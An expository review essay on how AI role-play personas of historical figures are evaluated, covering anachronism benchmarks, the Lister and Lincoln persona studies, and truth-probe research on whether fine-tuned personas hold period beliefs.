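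GPT-3.5 wrote the scenes and graded the results, and ChatGPT helped to write the questions. A high score therefore shows mainly that the persona matches GPT-3.5's portrayal of Beethoven. The team also chose not to test expertise, and did not ask the model trained to play Beethoven to compose any music. They wrote that a model playing a mathematician might struggle with hard problems but should still offer opinions on mathematics and show "its taste" in research.

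The sample answers from Newton show that a model can deny an anachronism and still answer out of character. Asked how he felt on his last plane journey, one Newton replied that he had never flown because the technology did not exist in his time, and added that his study of aerodynamics and the laws of motion had greatly helped the development of aviation. Another said only that no such thing existed during his time. Even the shorter reply is wrong for Newton, who could not have known that planes would be invented later and would have had to ask what the visitor meant by a plane.

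### Harry Potter at the end of his first year

In *TIMECHARA*, Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2024) found that only 57 of the 1,307 interview questions concerned the character's future, and that all 57 came from a different era or story. They considered such questions easy. A persona of Kelvin in 1862 is more likely to make a mistake about something from 1895 than about smartphones. The TIMECHARA benchmark tests for this kind of mistake by fixing a character at one moment in a story and asking about events shortly before or after it.

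The benchmark has 10,895 items about 14 characters from the *Harry Potter*, *Lord of the Rings*, *Twilight* and *Hunger Games* novels. GPT-4 extracted and summarised scenes from the books and listed who was there, so that questions could be generated with known answers. Some questions contain a deliberate mistake that the character should correct. The team tested models on a sample of 600 items, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. For each item, the judge received a label stating what the character should know, which the judge of Beethoven and Newton did not have. These labels made it much more accurate in a check against human marking.

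| Type of question | Example | GPT-4o errors | GPT-4o errors with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future | To first-year Harry: "Who is your wife?" | 54% | 5.5% |
| Past event, character absent | To Hermione: did you see Harry receive the Invisibility Cloak? | 26% | 16% |
| Past event, character present | The same question to Ron | 10% | 17% |
| Other past facts, true or altered | To first-year Harry, a Gryffindor: how did you become a Slytherin? | 34.5% | 31.5% |

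The prompt told the model which moment it was in and not to mention anything later, but GPT-4o still got more than half the future questions wrong. Retrieval from the novels raised GPT-4 Turbo's errors from 53.5% to 66.5%, because the passages revealed what happened next. Restricting retrieval to earlier passages lowered errors only to 50%. The model's training data presumably included the whole series, so it could reveal later events without the passages.

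The remedy, called Narrative-Experts, adds two checks before the persona answers. In the first, the same model identifies the book and chapter the question refers to. If that is later than the character's moment in the story, the software adds a note to the prompt saying so and telling the persona not to answer. The second check does the same for events the character did not witness. The persona improves because these checks are made outside the role, using knowledge of the whole plot. They sometimes misplace a scene, which explains why errors rose on events the character had witnessed.

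All 14 characters are fictional, which makes the task simpler than it would be for a scientist. A novel has numbered chapters and establishes who was present in a scene. No such record exists of everything Newton had read by 1687, and an idea rarely has a single date, since people suggest it, dispute it and forget it before it becomes common knowledge. The date-checker would also have to detect ideas that aren't named, such as the suggestion that solid rock might slowly flow. The benchmark's results are evidence about whether a model can withhold events, but not about whether it can withhold a later way of thinking.

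### Newer models and the same kind of question

The 2023 and 2024 scores come from older models. *CHARM* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on 20 characters from before 1900, half of them real, including Shakespeare, Confucius and Queen Victoria. Each model was asked whether the character knew of something modern, such as a smartphone. In a separate run, it was asked a multiple-choice question that took the modern thing for granted, such as what Shakespeare does when his smartphone battery dies. One of the five options was "I cannot answer that question". In 65% of cases, GPT-4o denied knowledge of the modern thing but answered the second question anyway. The figure was 4.5% for GPT-5.5 and 6.8% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, so current models would probably handle the Python question well.

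The models did much worse when asked about people and characters from later times. GPT-5.5, playing Shakespeare, might deny knowing Beth Harmon, the chess prodigy of *The Queen's Gambit*, and then correctly name the custodian who taught her to play. GPT-5.5 slipped this way in 87.8% of cases and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 55.6%. The format may exaggerate the problem, because "Who taught Beth Harmon how to play chess?" reads like a quiz question and a model may treat it as one. Still, the models had more trouble with the less absurd questions, and historians seldom ask anything as absurd as the question about the smartphone.

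In *Concept Incongruence*, Bai, Peng and colleagues (2025) had models play 100 real people who died between 1890 and 1993, and asked them about American presidents. On questions about presidents from after the character's death, Llama 3.1 8B declined to answer 18.7% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 9.6%. Llama often declined and answered in the same reply. For example, its Marie Curie said she didn't know who the 46th president was, then consulted her husband and reported that it was Joe Biden.

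A stricter prompt fixed most of this. It included the year of death and an instruction to compare it with the date of the event, which raised Llama's refusals by 75.5 percentage points. But on the questions Llama still answered, ordinary role-play had already lowered its accuracy from 100% to 92%, and the stricter prompt lowered it by another 6.5 points. These are small or older models and the questions are narrow, so the exact figures may not carry over. The trade-off still matters for historical experts, because a persona that lacks knowledge its subject had is also unfaithful.

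### The wrong people in Vienna

A persona can also misrepresent its own period without using any later knowledge. *Analysing Historical Distortion in Large Language Model Roleplay* (Glasauer, Jahrmann and Brandstetter, 2026) describes a game about the murder of Moritz Schlick, the philosopher at the centre of the Vienna Circle, whom a former student shot in 1936. Visitors to an exhibition in Vienna played a time traveller investigating what led to the murder. One of five language models ran the game, instructed to stick to historical facts and offer four choices at each turn.

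Of the 206 games the researchers collected, 79 lasted long enough to develop a story. They extracted the full names of the people in those stories and checked them by hand. They could find no trace of six of the 37, and seven more were only mentioned. Of the 24 historical people who appeared in person, only eight could have been in the city, and those eight included Schlick and his murderer. (The paper checks for July 1936, but the murder took place on 22 June. The slip probably makes little difference to the count.)

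The count combines all the models and leaves out anyone identified only by surname, so it can't be used to rank the models. GPT-4o named the fewest people per game and Llama 3.1 the most, and when a model names fewer people, there are fewer chances to find an error. But the result shows a kind of error that questions about smartphones miss. A philosopher who had died or left Vienna by 1936 is not a modern reference, and most players would have had no reason to doubt his presence, so finding the error requires looking up where he was that summer.

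### One score for the whole persona

Few evaluators check at that level of detail. Many ask a model judge how well a reply fits the character and record a single score. Li and colleagues tested such judges on near misses and showed how often the judges fail. They attribute the failures to what they call "holistic appraisal hallucination", in which a judge gives a fluent, helpful reply a high mark even though it is out of character.

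Their alternative, PRISM, has the judge consider three dimensions separately: task framing (what the reply is trying to do), interpersonal stance (how it treats the other person) and linguistic style. For each dimension *d*, the judge model chooses between three labels. A means the reply fits the persona, B means the evidence is unclear and C means the reply goes against it. PRISM doesn't simply record the choice. It takes the score *s* that the model assigns to each label, which is a log-probability, and converts the three scores into shares that add up to one:

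q_d(A) = exp(s_A) / [exp(s_A) + exp(s_B) + exp(s_C)]

The final score is the average of q_d(A) over the three dimensions.

On the near-miss test, the strict measure counts a success only if the judge scores the right reply above every wrong one. Qwen2.5, an open model, succeeded in 36.5% of cases when it gave one overall mark and in 68.2% when it used PRISM. The PRISM result is well above the roughly 45% that GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, achieved with overall marks.

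That comparison somewhat overstates PRISM's advantage. A judge marking out of five often gives two replies the same mark, and the strict measure treats a tie as a failure. PRISM's scores are fine-grained and rarely tie. On a second measure, which compares replies in pairs and gives half credit for ties, PRISM with Qwen scored 80.9% and GPT-5.4 scored 79.1%. Much of GPT-5.4's apparent weakness therefore came from tied marks rather than from preferring the wrong reply. PRISM's improvement over Qwen's own overall marks holds up better, since those marks reached only 71.7% on the paired measure. Li and colleagues also found that changing the scale from five points to seven could noticeably alter the judges' results, which is a weakness in a measurement method.

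PRISM would not detect a modern physicist's answer written in Kelvin's prose, because none of its three dimensions measures what the character knows or how he argues. An evaluator of historical experts could also use separate scores, for the knowledge boundary, beliefs, method and errors, but should be wary of averaging them. If voice, manner and method were averaged equally, a reply with perfect voice and manner but none of the expert's method would still get two thirds of the marks.

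The Harry Potter tests show that improving one score can lower another. With the remedy, GPT-4o's accuracy on questions about the future rose from 46% to 94.5%, but its personality score fell from 6.26 to 6.02 out of 7. According to Ahn and colleagues, the judge seemed to give higher personality scores to characters who talked freely about things they could not know, since admitting ignorance gives a character less chance to show his personality.

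### Declining to answer and reasoning from the evidence

Newton could only plead ignorance if asked about plane journeys. An interviewer could instead describe a flat board moving through air, tilted upwards by 3°, and ask how the force on it changes when the tilt doubles to 6°. Newton could understand this question and answer it using the methods in his *Principia*.

For a thin medium, Newton treated resistance as the effect of separate particles striking a body. If a board is tilted at angle α to the flow, the number of particles that hit it and the perpendicular speed at which they hit are both proportional to sin α. The force is therefore proportional to sin²α, so doubling a small tilt makes it about four times as large. A modern engineer would answer that the force roughly doubles, because air flows around a wing as a continuous fluid and lift at small angles is roughly proportional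 to the angle. A persona that answers "four times" and gives the particle argument is reasoning from Newton's premises. If it answers "twice", it is reasoning like a generic expert, even if it acts puzzled by aeroplanes. Newton treated continuous fluids such as water differently, so a historian would first have to decide which theory he would have applied to air. No one seems to have run this test.

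Researchers face a closely related problem when they test language models' forecasting on past events, because the test is worthless if the model uses what happened next. *TEMPO*, by Zhang and Stadie (2026), reports that instructions to ignore later information fail when that information is causally relevant to the prediction. This suggests why the Python question is so undemanding. Nothing Beethoven would want to discuss depends on Python, so a model can easily leave it out. Perry's idea of a mobile interior bears directly on the age of the Earth, so a model discussing that subject has to reason without using it.

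Zhang and Stadie propose training in two stages. The first penalises claims from after the cutoff date until they disappear, and the second rewards performance on the task, which in forecasting means being right. The first stage would suit a historical persona, but the second would need a different target, because a faithful Kelvin persona has to get the Earth's age wrong.

*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) inspects the reasoning itself by splitting a model's explanation into single claims and estimating the date τ(c) when each claim *c* became public knowledge. If the model is supposed to be reasoning at time t_ref, a claim leaks when τ(c) > t_ref. The method gives each leaked claim a weight based on its Shapley value, which is the average change in the prediction when that claim is added to different combinations of the others. An 1862 persona that called itself Lord Kelvin would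 leak a later title, but this would have almost no weight. If it raised its estimate of the Earth's age to allow for currents in the solid Earth, the leak would weigh heavily.

This approach has two gaps when the subject is a person. What Newton or Kelvin knew differs from what the public knew at the time, and later knowledge can affect an answer without being stated in it. *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (2026) demonstrates the second gap with simulated survey respondents, who rated real items and matched stand-ins. Even when the prompt said that a respondent had never heard of an item, the models rated well-regarded real items higher than their stand-ins. This effect could be detected only by comparing the ratings, since the answers contained no forbidden facts.

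*ArcANE* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published test of reasoning at a fixed moment. It puts the same dilemma to a character at several stages of a book, then scores what the character does and the thinking behind it. The thinking is divided into what prompted the response, how the character saw the situation, what he wanted and how he went about it. All six models tested did best when given an outline of how the character had changed up to that chapter, which beat the next best kind of background material by 2.2 to 8.4 points.

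A language model wrote the reference answers, so the test partly measures agreement between models. Most of the characters are fictional, but one of the five books in the main evaluation is Benjamin Franklin's autobiography. The outlines follow changes in values, motives and relationships, so the benchmark doesn't test how Franklin reasoned about electricity.

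## Lister and Lincoln: personas checked against the historical record

A benchmark with a hundred characters can't test any of them in depth. The alternative is to pick one person with a large archive and check the persona against it. Researchers have tried this with Joseph Lister, the British surgeon who pioneered antiseptic surgery in the 1860s, and have planned it in more detail for Abraham Lincoln. The Lister project has results from a weak test. The Lincoln test is stronger, but nobody has reported running it at scale.

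### How the Lister persona worked

In *Speaking with the Past*, DaCosta (2025) built a Lister persona on GPT-4o using OpenAI's GPT Builder, which lets people customise ChatGPT without programming. He uploaded Lister's 1874 letter to Louis Pasteur, the two volumes of Lister's collected papers, a 1918 biography by Rickman Godlee, and articles about Lister from 1920 and 1967. The model retrieved passages from these sources as it answered, with web browsing switched off.

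The instructions told the Lister persona to speak like a Victorian gentleman scientist with a Quaker upbringing. It had to take its tone, vocabulary and reasoning from Lister's own papers and its facts from Godlee, and use the two articles only for historical background. It also had to avoid contractions, call users "esteemed inquirer", show no prejudice and ignore anything that happened after Lister's death in 1912.

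DaCosta then wrote 14 questions and an expected answer for each.

| Level | Questions | Example | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 3 | Who suggested you visit Edinburgh to watch the surgeon James Syme? | William Sharpey |
| Moderate | 4 | Why did you keep changing your antiseptic techniques? | Continuous improvement, guided by results and scientific reasoning |
| Complex | 4 | How did you justify strong carbolic acid when it irritated tissue? | Infection was worse than temporary irritation |
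| Out of scope | 3 | What do you think of penicillin? | He has never heard of it |

He asked the questions one at a time, in five sessions over a week, and compared the replies with the answers he expected. He concluded that the persona showed "strong fidelity to Lister's voice", with minor lapses in its sense of time and some embellishment.

### The lapses

In one session the persona described Lister's birthplace, Upton, as close to London but "not yet absorbed by" it, which implies knowledge of how London later grew. DaCosta suspects that GPT-4o's original training sometimes influenced the answers. Here a document he uploaded is the more likely source, because the 1967 article describes Upton as "then near but now in London". Kelvin's reprinted footnotes could cause the same kind of error in a retrieval system.

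Another reply mentioned "those minute organisms now known as microbes", and DaCosta flagged "now known as" as a possible anachronism. The word "microbe" dates from 1878, so the phrase would be an anachronism for Lister in 1867. But Lister wrote about microbes in 1890, and this persona's knowledge runs to 1912. There is no way to decide whether the phrase is a mistake, because the persona has a cutoff year for its knowledge but isn't set in a particular year.

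DaCosta also missed at least one lapse. Asked about sevoflurane, a modern anaesthetic, the persona said it didn't know the drug but could speak "from the standpoint of mid-19th century progress". He quotes this reply as an example of good temporal grounding, but a Victorian probably wouldn't have described his own standpoint that way.

The Lister persona's embellishments were milder than the Beethoven model's false statement that his mother was a seamstress. When asked who had sent Lister to Edinburgh, the persona correctly added that Syme later became his father-in-law. DaCosta objected only that such details were irrelevant to the question.

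### Who checked the answers

DaCosta chose the sources, wrote the instructions, revised the persona until its answers matched the sources, wrote the questions and judged the results. An academic who knew Lister's work advised him early on, but no outside expert rated the answers. DaCosta openly presents this as a method that a teacher without institutional support could copy. But his verdict is weak evidence, because he knew what every reply should contain and had spent weeks or months trying to make the persona produce it.

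He did not run a blind check, in which a judge rates answers without knowing their origin. He compared the persona only with his own earlier version, which used an older model and fewer of Lister's writings. He could have asked GPT-4o the same questions with no documents and a one-line instruction to be Lister. Without that comparison, nobody can tell what the archive added, because GPT-4o could presumably already state that Lister was a Quaker who admired Pasteur and used carbolic acid.

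Some of the persona's apparent fidelity comes from the instructions. DaCosta illustrates its introspection with the line "It pained me deeply to witness the afflictions caused by septic disease", but his instructions included a sample sentence that begins "It pained me deeply to witness the affliction caused by sepsis". He accepts that the replies may reveal as much about the assumptions in his instructions as about Lister.

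The expected answers are also open to doubt, because Lister's own papers directly support only five of the 14. For the question about informed consent, the supporting passage is about Lister's reluctance to leave aftercare to other doctors, not consent. For the question about carbolic acid, the persona called irritation "a trifling inconvenience" compared with sepsis, which fits the expected answer well. But that answer is more favourable to Lister than the passage cited to support it, in which he admits that undiluted acid had caused "a certain amount of sloughing", meaning that tissue died and came away. He later reduced the acid's strength because of such damage, according to *Joseph Lister (1827-1912)*, a medical history article.

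### The carbolic spray

None of the questions mentions the carbolic spray, Lister's best-known invention, which he came to regret. *Joseph Lister and Infection from the Air* (Lidwell, 1987) traces this change of mind through Lister's own publications.

Pasteur had shown that germs floating in the air cause putrefaction. Lister treated wounds with carbolic acid to kill the germs, but he worried that one might fall into a wound during an operation, become enclosed in a blood clot and escape the acid. So he began spraying carbolic acid into the air around the patient.

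By 1881 Lister had two reasons to doubt that the spray was necessary. Normal serum, the fluid part of blood, seemed to stop individual bacteria from growing unless several acted together, so concentrated dirt looked more dangerous than germs scattered through the air. His results had also improved while he was perfecting both the spray and his other precautions, so he couldn't be sure that the spray had caused the improvement. According to *Abdominal Surgery and Listerism*, a contemporary account of him speaking in public, he said he was not yet ready to give up the spray but might well have done so by the next meeting, two years later. The Science Museum Group's *Carbolic steam spray used by Joseph Lister* dates his abandonment of the spray to 1887. In 1890 he wrote, "I feel ashamed that I should ever have recommended it".

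Asked whether surgeons should use the spray, a faithful Lister persona would recommend it in the mid-1870s, waver in 1881 and apologise for it in 1890. A persona whose only specified date is Lister's death could give any of these answers. Going by Lidwell's page references, both the argument for the spray and the apology seem to be in the second volume of the collected papers, which the persona had. Retrieval systems of this kind usually select passages by their similarity to the question, and a passage from the wrong decade can be just as similar.

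DaCosta came nearest to this with the question about changing techniques. The persona replied that the changes had followed "a sober and continuous process of experimental refinement". That is fair as a general description, and Worboys (2013), in *Joseph Lister and the performance of antiseptic surgery*, also treats the pursuit of "improvement" as central to Lister's practice. But the persona's description would fit almost any successful surgeon, and it could produce it without knowing about any of Lister's mistakes.

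A better question would set the persona in 1880, tell it about the serum experiments and ask what should change in the operating theatre. Lister's reasoning leads him to doubt the spray but keep using it for the time being, whereas a generic expert would probably tell him to switch it off and wash his hands.

Setting the persona in 1890 would test it for the opposite mistake. By then Lister thought surgeons could disregard particles in the air altogether. Lidwell describes how some infections persisted despite clean hands and instruments, which led twentieth-century researchers to study the air again and hospitals to adopt ventilation designed to keep contaminated air out of operating theatres. A faithful Lister of 1890 should therefore be more dismissive of airborne germs than a modern surgeon.

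### Lincoln on going to war

Jacob Thomas, a data scientist who trained as an epidemiologist, began a 2026 talk to software engineers with a Lincoln persona running on Claude Opus 4.7. He had set the persona in 1847, which he revealed near the end of the talk. In *The Miranda Hypothesis*, Thomas (2026) recounts asking it when a president may take the country to war without Congress. The persona acknowledged that Congress declares war but claimed "inherent executive authority" to act in an emergency, adding that "history has vindicated those who acted to preserve the Union".

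In 1847 Lincoln was a new congressman, about to attack President Polk over the war with Mexico, and no state had yet left the Union. His law partner, William Herndon, thought a president could invade a neighbouring country if he judged it necessary to repel an invasion. Lincoln replied in a letter in February 1848 that this would let a president make war whenever he chose to say it was necessary. He wrote that the Constitution gave the decision to Congress because kings had always dragged their people into wars while claiming to act for the people's good. The persona's exception for emergencies is close to Herndon's position, which Lincoln was attacking.

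Thomas is right that the answer is wrong for 1847, but his objections to its wording are less reliable. He lists "energy and dispatch" among its faults. Alexander Hamilton used both words about the presidency in *Federalist* No. 70, published in 1788, so Lincoln could easily have known them. They fit the period, so a search for modern vocabulary would not have flagged them, but they don't suit Lincoln as a Whig, because his party had formed largely in opposition to a strong president.

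### The Miranda Hypothesis

Thomas blames such errors on popular culture, a hypothesis he named after Lin-Manuel Miranda, who wrote the 2015 musical *Hamilton*. He claims that a model's training text contains far more recent material about a famous person than writing by that person. The *Federalist Papers*, which Hamilton wrote with two others, come to about 175,000 words, while reviews, lyrics, lesson plans and fan discussion of the musical keep accumulating. Training to predict the next word doesn't automatically give a letter from 1789 more authority than a tweet from 2019. The model therefore produces a blend of periods that sounds right to modern users but doesn't match the person at any point in his life. Thomas adds that later training on human ratings could make this worse, because the raters also know the musical and may reward its version of Hamilton.

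Each step is plausible, but he hasn't measured any of them in a model. In an earlier working paper, *The Halpern Memo*, Thomas (2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of the text about Hamilton, with 62% from the musical and 8% from Hamilton's own writings, but says the real proportions are unknown. His best evidence of the musical's influence concerns people rather than models. Visitors to the Schuyler Mansion, the family home of Hamilton's wife, arrived believing that her parents had only three children, all daughters, because the musical features three sisters. Her parents had 15 children, eight of whom reached adulthood.

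His examples from models have other possible explanations. When he asked a Hamilton persona why it worked so hard, it talked about being an orphan and an immigrant and about leaving a legacy, a story found in biographies as well as in the musical. The Lincoln answer is even harder to attribute to popular culture. Thomas compares it to Steven Spielberg's film *Lincoln*, but the real Lincoln defended sweeping emergency powers once he was president. In an 1864 letter to the newspaper editor Albert Hodges, he argued that otherwise unconstitutional measures might become lawful if they were indispensable to preserving the Constitution. A model drawing only on Lincoln's own writings could therefore still give the 1847 Lincoln the wrong opinion.

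A more direct test would use mistakes found only in the musical. For example, one of the sisters says that her father has no sons, though he had several. If a Hamilton persona agreed, that would be good evidence of the musical's influence, because the mistake would not come from the letters or a competent biography. Thomas reports no test of this kind. The test would be easy to run, and a current model might well pass it, which would count against the strongest version of his hypothesis.

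In Thomas's other Hamilton example, the persona was asked about slavery. It called slavery a moral contradiction that it had opposed throughout its public life, and cited Hamilton's membership in the New York Manumission Society. Thomas objects that this leaves out a disputed record, including transactions involving enslaved people that Hamilton conducted for relatives and clients. A historian should mention those transactions, but Hamilton may not have volunteered them to a stranger who asked for his opinion. An evaluator therefore needs to compare the persona's answer with both how Hamilton presented himself on slavery and what historians now know he did.

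### The test built with a historian

The hypothesis came from criticism by Rick Halpern, an emeritus historian at the University of Toronto. He pointed out that Thomas's personas had names but no dates, so a user could request Jefferson without specifying whether he was president yet. Halpern and Thomas then designed the Prism Experiment, which tests whether a model can keep four versions of Lincoln distinct.

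| Date | Lincoln's position |
|---|---|
| 1847 | Whig congressman who challenges Polk's war |
| 1858 | Opponent of slavery who says he doesn't favour citizenship for Black Americans |
| 1860 | Defender of the Union who promises to leave slavery alone where it exists |
| 1862–65 | Wartime president who frees slaves by executive order |

Thomas plans to create each Lincoln in three ways. One persona gets only the date, another also gets Lincoln's writings from the time, and the third gets a modern biography instead of the writings. All of them will answer the same five questions, for a total of 60 answers. The questions cover the president's war powers, free labour, when a higher duty justifies breaking the law, who belongs to a free people, and what equality means. Halpern wrote them to bring out differences in argument, since a model can recall dates from its training.

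A historian who doesn't know which persona wrote which answer scores each one for freedom from anachronism (40%), consistency with the documents (35%) and plausibility in context (25%). Halpern left out a score for sounding like Lincoln because a good imitation of his prose could compensate for bad history. Thomas predicts that the personas given only a date will be the most anachronistic and those given Lincoln's own writings the least. He expects the biography to produce a misleadingly coherent Lincoln, since biographers make a life look more consistent than it was and Lincoln was often ambiguous on purpose.

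He presented no results, only one date-only answer that failed the historian's criteria and a prediction that an answer based on the documents would do better. The failed answer shows that a model can have the 1847 Lincoln make a wartime argument, but not how often that happens, whether documents prevent it, or whether films and musicals cause it. Even if the personas given Lincoln's writings clearly succeeded, that would show that documents help, but not what caused the original error.

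The scoring could also favour the predicted winner. Thomas defines documentary consistency as following only the supplied sources, but the date-only personas have none. Historians would need to score all three against the same set of documents. The plan also seems to call for one answer per question, although he says the answers vary from run to run.

### Turning an archive into a test

DaCosta let both biographies and Lister's papers count as evidence of what Lister thought. The Lincoln design improves on this by separating them so that the difference can be measured, but the primary sources still aren't neutral. Thomas acknowledges that choosing which of Lincoln's texts to supply is an interpretation. Archives are already selective, too. Lister wanted the public kept out of his private life, and after his death his trustees decided how much to reveal, according to *Illustrations from the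 Wellcome Institute Library*. Godlee, whose biography supplied most of the persona's personal facts, was Lister's nephew and corresponded with the trustees about how much to reveal.

Neither design handles disagreement between historians well. DaCosta wrote one expected answer per question and asked ChatGPT to check his sources for bias. In the Lincoln test, Halpern wrote the questions, the scoring rules and a sealed set of reference answers, and he appears to have done the scoring too. Blind scoring keeps him from favouring a particular persona but can't show whether another historian would agree with him. Experts disagreed badly when they tried to identify genuine Victorian prose, and Lincoln's intentions in 1858 are harder to judge. If two or three historians scored the answers independently, the researchers could at least mark the disputed questions and accept more than one answer to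 them.

The Lincoln design handles dates much better than a single cutoff at his death would, but its last period is still broad. In August 1862, Lincoln wrote to the editor Horace Greeley that his main aim was to save the Union, whether or not that meant freeing any slaves. In March 1865, his second inaugural address presented the war as a possible divine punishment for slavery. A persona set in 1862 that gave the 1865 view would be wrong, and the test might not detect the error.

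An earlier version of the plan had AI agents question the Lincoln persona and then challenge its answers with prepared objections, partly to keep Thomas's enthusiasm out of the conversation. The talk doesn't mention the objections. They would be worth keeping, because a persona can paraphrase a letter it was given without being able to defend it.

The Herndon letter could itself serve as a test. It dates from February 1848, so researchers could give the persona only what Lincoln had written by the end of 1847, present Herndon's argument and compare the persona's reply with Lincoln's. But such a famous letter was very probably in the model's training data, so a good reply might be recall. An obscure or unpublished letter would make a cleaner test.

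## Darwin and Aristotle: does the model hold the beliefs it states?

Researchers can use an archive to confirm that a persona states what the person believed, but the statement may have no influence on anything else the model does. A Darwin persona could say that a luminiferous aether carries light and then answer every further question about light from modern physics, because the modern account is still in the network. Sturgeon and colleagues looked for this problem inside two open models, and Darwin was one of the personas they tested. They use Aristotle only as an opening example, in which a model can say that the Earth orbits the Sun and then say the opposite when playing Aristotle.

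An actor can play Kelvin well without believing that the Earth is 98 million years old. Similarly, a model may play a persona faithfully while representing the persona's beliefs as false, as long as modern knowledge doesn't affect its answers. So the study measures the model's internal activity and also runs two tests of its behaviour. The first checks whether the persona stands by a belief when a user questions it, and the second checks whether the persona uses that belief to answer a further question.

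### How a truth probe works

As a model processes text, each layer represents every token as a list of numbers, called activations. In Llama 3.3 70B, the larger of the two models, the list has 8,192 entries. A *truth probe* is a simple classifier that estimates from such a list whether the model represents a statement as true.

To build one, the researchers took 800 true and 800 false statements about simple matters of fact, ran them through the model and recorded the activations at the last token of each, by which point the model had read the whole statement. They then fitted a logistic regression, which finds a weight for every entry so that the weighted sum is high for true statements and low for false ones. If *h* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights and *b* a constant, the score is

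s = w·h + b

and the estimated probability that the statement is true is 1/(1 + e^(−s)).

The probe can then score new statements. The researchers gave the model a persona, put a statement in the user's turn and read the activations at its last token. Raw scores are hard to compare, because chat formatting shifts them and fine-tuning changes the network itself. For fine-tuned models, the researchers therefore trained a fresh probe on the altered network and rescaled its scores:

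c = (s − F)/(T − F)

Here *F* is the average score of false statements and *T* is the average score of true ones, so a typical false statement falls at 0 on this scale and a typical true one at 1. If training moved Darwin's statements about the aether from 0 to 1, the model would now represent them much like ordinary facts, at least by the probe's measure.

### Fifteen personas and two lists of falsehoods

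The ten real people are Darwin, Marie Curie, Ada Lovelace, Alan Turing, Nikola Tesla, Machiavelli, Herodotus, Thucydides, Richard Nixon and Ibn al-Haytham, a medieval pioneer of optics. The five period types are an Athenian chronicler, an Abbasid philosopher, a Renaissance adviser, a Victorian spiritualist and a 1930s radio engineer. The types help show whether a result depends on the details of one person's life.

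Each persona has two matched lists of false statements, one that the person would have believed and one that the person would have rejected. Each list has 120 statements, about half on the person's own field and half on general knowledge of the time.

For the behavioural tests, the researchers took a false claim that the historical figure believed and wrote it into a conversation as the persona's own words. In the challenge test, the user replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." and a model judge decided whether the persona stood by its claim. In the reasoning test, the user asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. For example, a user might ask whether light could cross a region without aether, and a persona reasoning from Darwin's belief in the aether should say no.

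### In character, but easily talked out of a belief

With only a system prompt, Llama answered as the persona every time the researchers asked about its name, birthplace, era, occupation and most important person. On open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, a model judge gave the prompted personas an average of 59 out of 100 for staying in character. After fine-tuning, Llama answered as the persona on 98.4% of the identity questions, and its average score on the open questions rose to 86.8. Qwen 3 8B, the smaller model, had very similar results.

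The fine-tuned personas were more convincing, but their beliefs had hardly moved:

| Model and training | Shift towards "true" | Defended when challenged | Reasoned from the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Llama, deeper character training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Qwen, persona fine-tuning | +0.04 | 17.3% | 26.4% |
| Qwen, deeper character training | +0.089 | 41.6% | 53.8% |

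Sturgeon and colleagues plot the defence rate for prompted personas but don't give a number. They report that the rate rises with each deeper method of making a persona, so personas made with a system prompt, the kind most users meet, defended their beliefs even less often than the fine-tuned ones.

The fine-tuned Llama personas defended a statement 64.9% of the time when it was true and the person would have accepted it, but only 0.5% of the time when it was false and the person would have rejected it. Whether the person would have believed a falsehood had some effect on how often the personas defended it, but whether a statement was true had a much larger effect. The personas also often retracted a belief while staying in role, for example by withdrawing a Victorian belief in a Victorian voice.

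The paper reports only the share of replies that the judge labelled as clearly defending the claim, so a low defence rate may reflect hedging or incoherent replies as well as retractions. Darwin's system prompt describes him as modest and willing to acknowledge uncertainty. A reply that softened his claim might therefore be in character, but the test would count it as a failure to defend.

The training examples probably explain some of the weakness. All 15 personas learned from answers to the same 300 questions, such as whether people can truly change and which smell takes you back somewhere, to which Darwin answers the forests of Brazil. Such answers teach the model a persona's voice and biography, but are unlikely to mention period beliefs such as the aether. Training on more examples didn't make the personas defend those beliefs more firmly. When the researchers trained Llama on 7,049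 examples of Ada Lovelace in conversation, using a gentler training recipe, it defended her period's beliefs only 3.3% of the time.

### Why the protection gap is compatible with shallow role-play

One result, the "protection gap", seems to contradict all this. The researchers calculated it as the change in score for falsehoods the person believed minus the change for falsehoods the person rejected. On Llama, the gap was +0.93 for fine-tuning and +0.86 for prompting, and it was positive for all 15 personas under both methods. A gap of +0.93 looks very large next to a shift of +0.05.

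But the gap is relative, and it can be large even if no belief moves towards "true". At one measured layer, prompting lowered the scores of believed falsehoods by 0.91 and those of rejected falsehoods by 1.88, which gives a gap of 0.97. The scores of simple truths fell even further, by 2.38, so the persona lowered scores in general and lowered those of its own beliefs least.

The +0.93 is also in raw probe scores, not on the scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers gave Qwen 32 biographical facts about a persona, without the persona's name, the same gap was +1.18 in raw scores and +0.033 on the scale from 0 to 1.

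The gap is still evidence that personas affect the two kinds of falsehood differently, though much of the difference may come from the period and not the person. On Llama, the gap was +0.88 with facts about the right person, +0.67 with facts from the other 14 personas, and +0.33 with encyclopaedia facts about unrelated subjects. About three quarters of the effect appeared without the right biography. A model that merely became old-fashioned would show much of the gap, which makes it harder to use the gap to distinguish Darwin from his contemporaries. On Qwen, only the right biography produced the effect, so the Llama result may not generalise.

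In the study, a separate classifier also distinguished believed from rejected falsehoods with 95.2% accuracy, using a direction in the activations almost unrelated to the truth probe's. The model may represent what Darwin would endorse separately from what is true, which would let it play him without changing what it represents as true. However, the instructions for writing the rejected list asked for invented historical events as well as scientific errors, so the classifier may have partly learned to tell different kinds of falsehood apart.

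### What deeper training changes

The deeper method, Open Character Training, starts with a short constitution that describes a character's voice and worldview. Another model, DeepSeek V4, answers questions according to it. The researchers then train the target model to prefer those answers to its own out-of-character ones, and finally fine-tune it on passages in which the character reflects on itself. Unlike the 300 shared questions, the constitution describes the character's worldview explicitly.

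Character training made the personas much firmer, as the table shows. Its shift of +0.124 is not directly comparable with the +0.05 from fine-tuning, because the first measures how far believed falsehoods rose relative to rejected ones and the second measures how far the believed ones rose in absolute terms. On a like-for-like measure at a deeper layer, character training gave a shift of +0.201 and ordinary fine-tuning gave almost no shift. On Qwen, character training gave +0.089 and fine-tuning gave +0.047.

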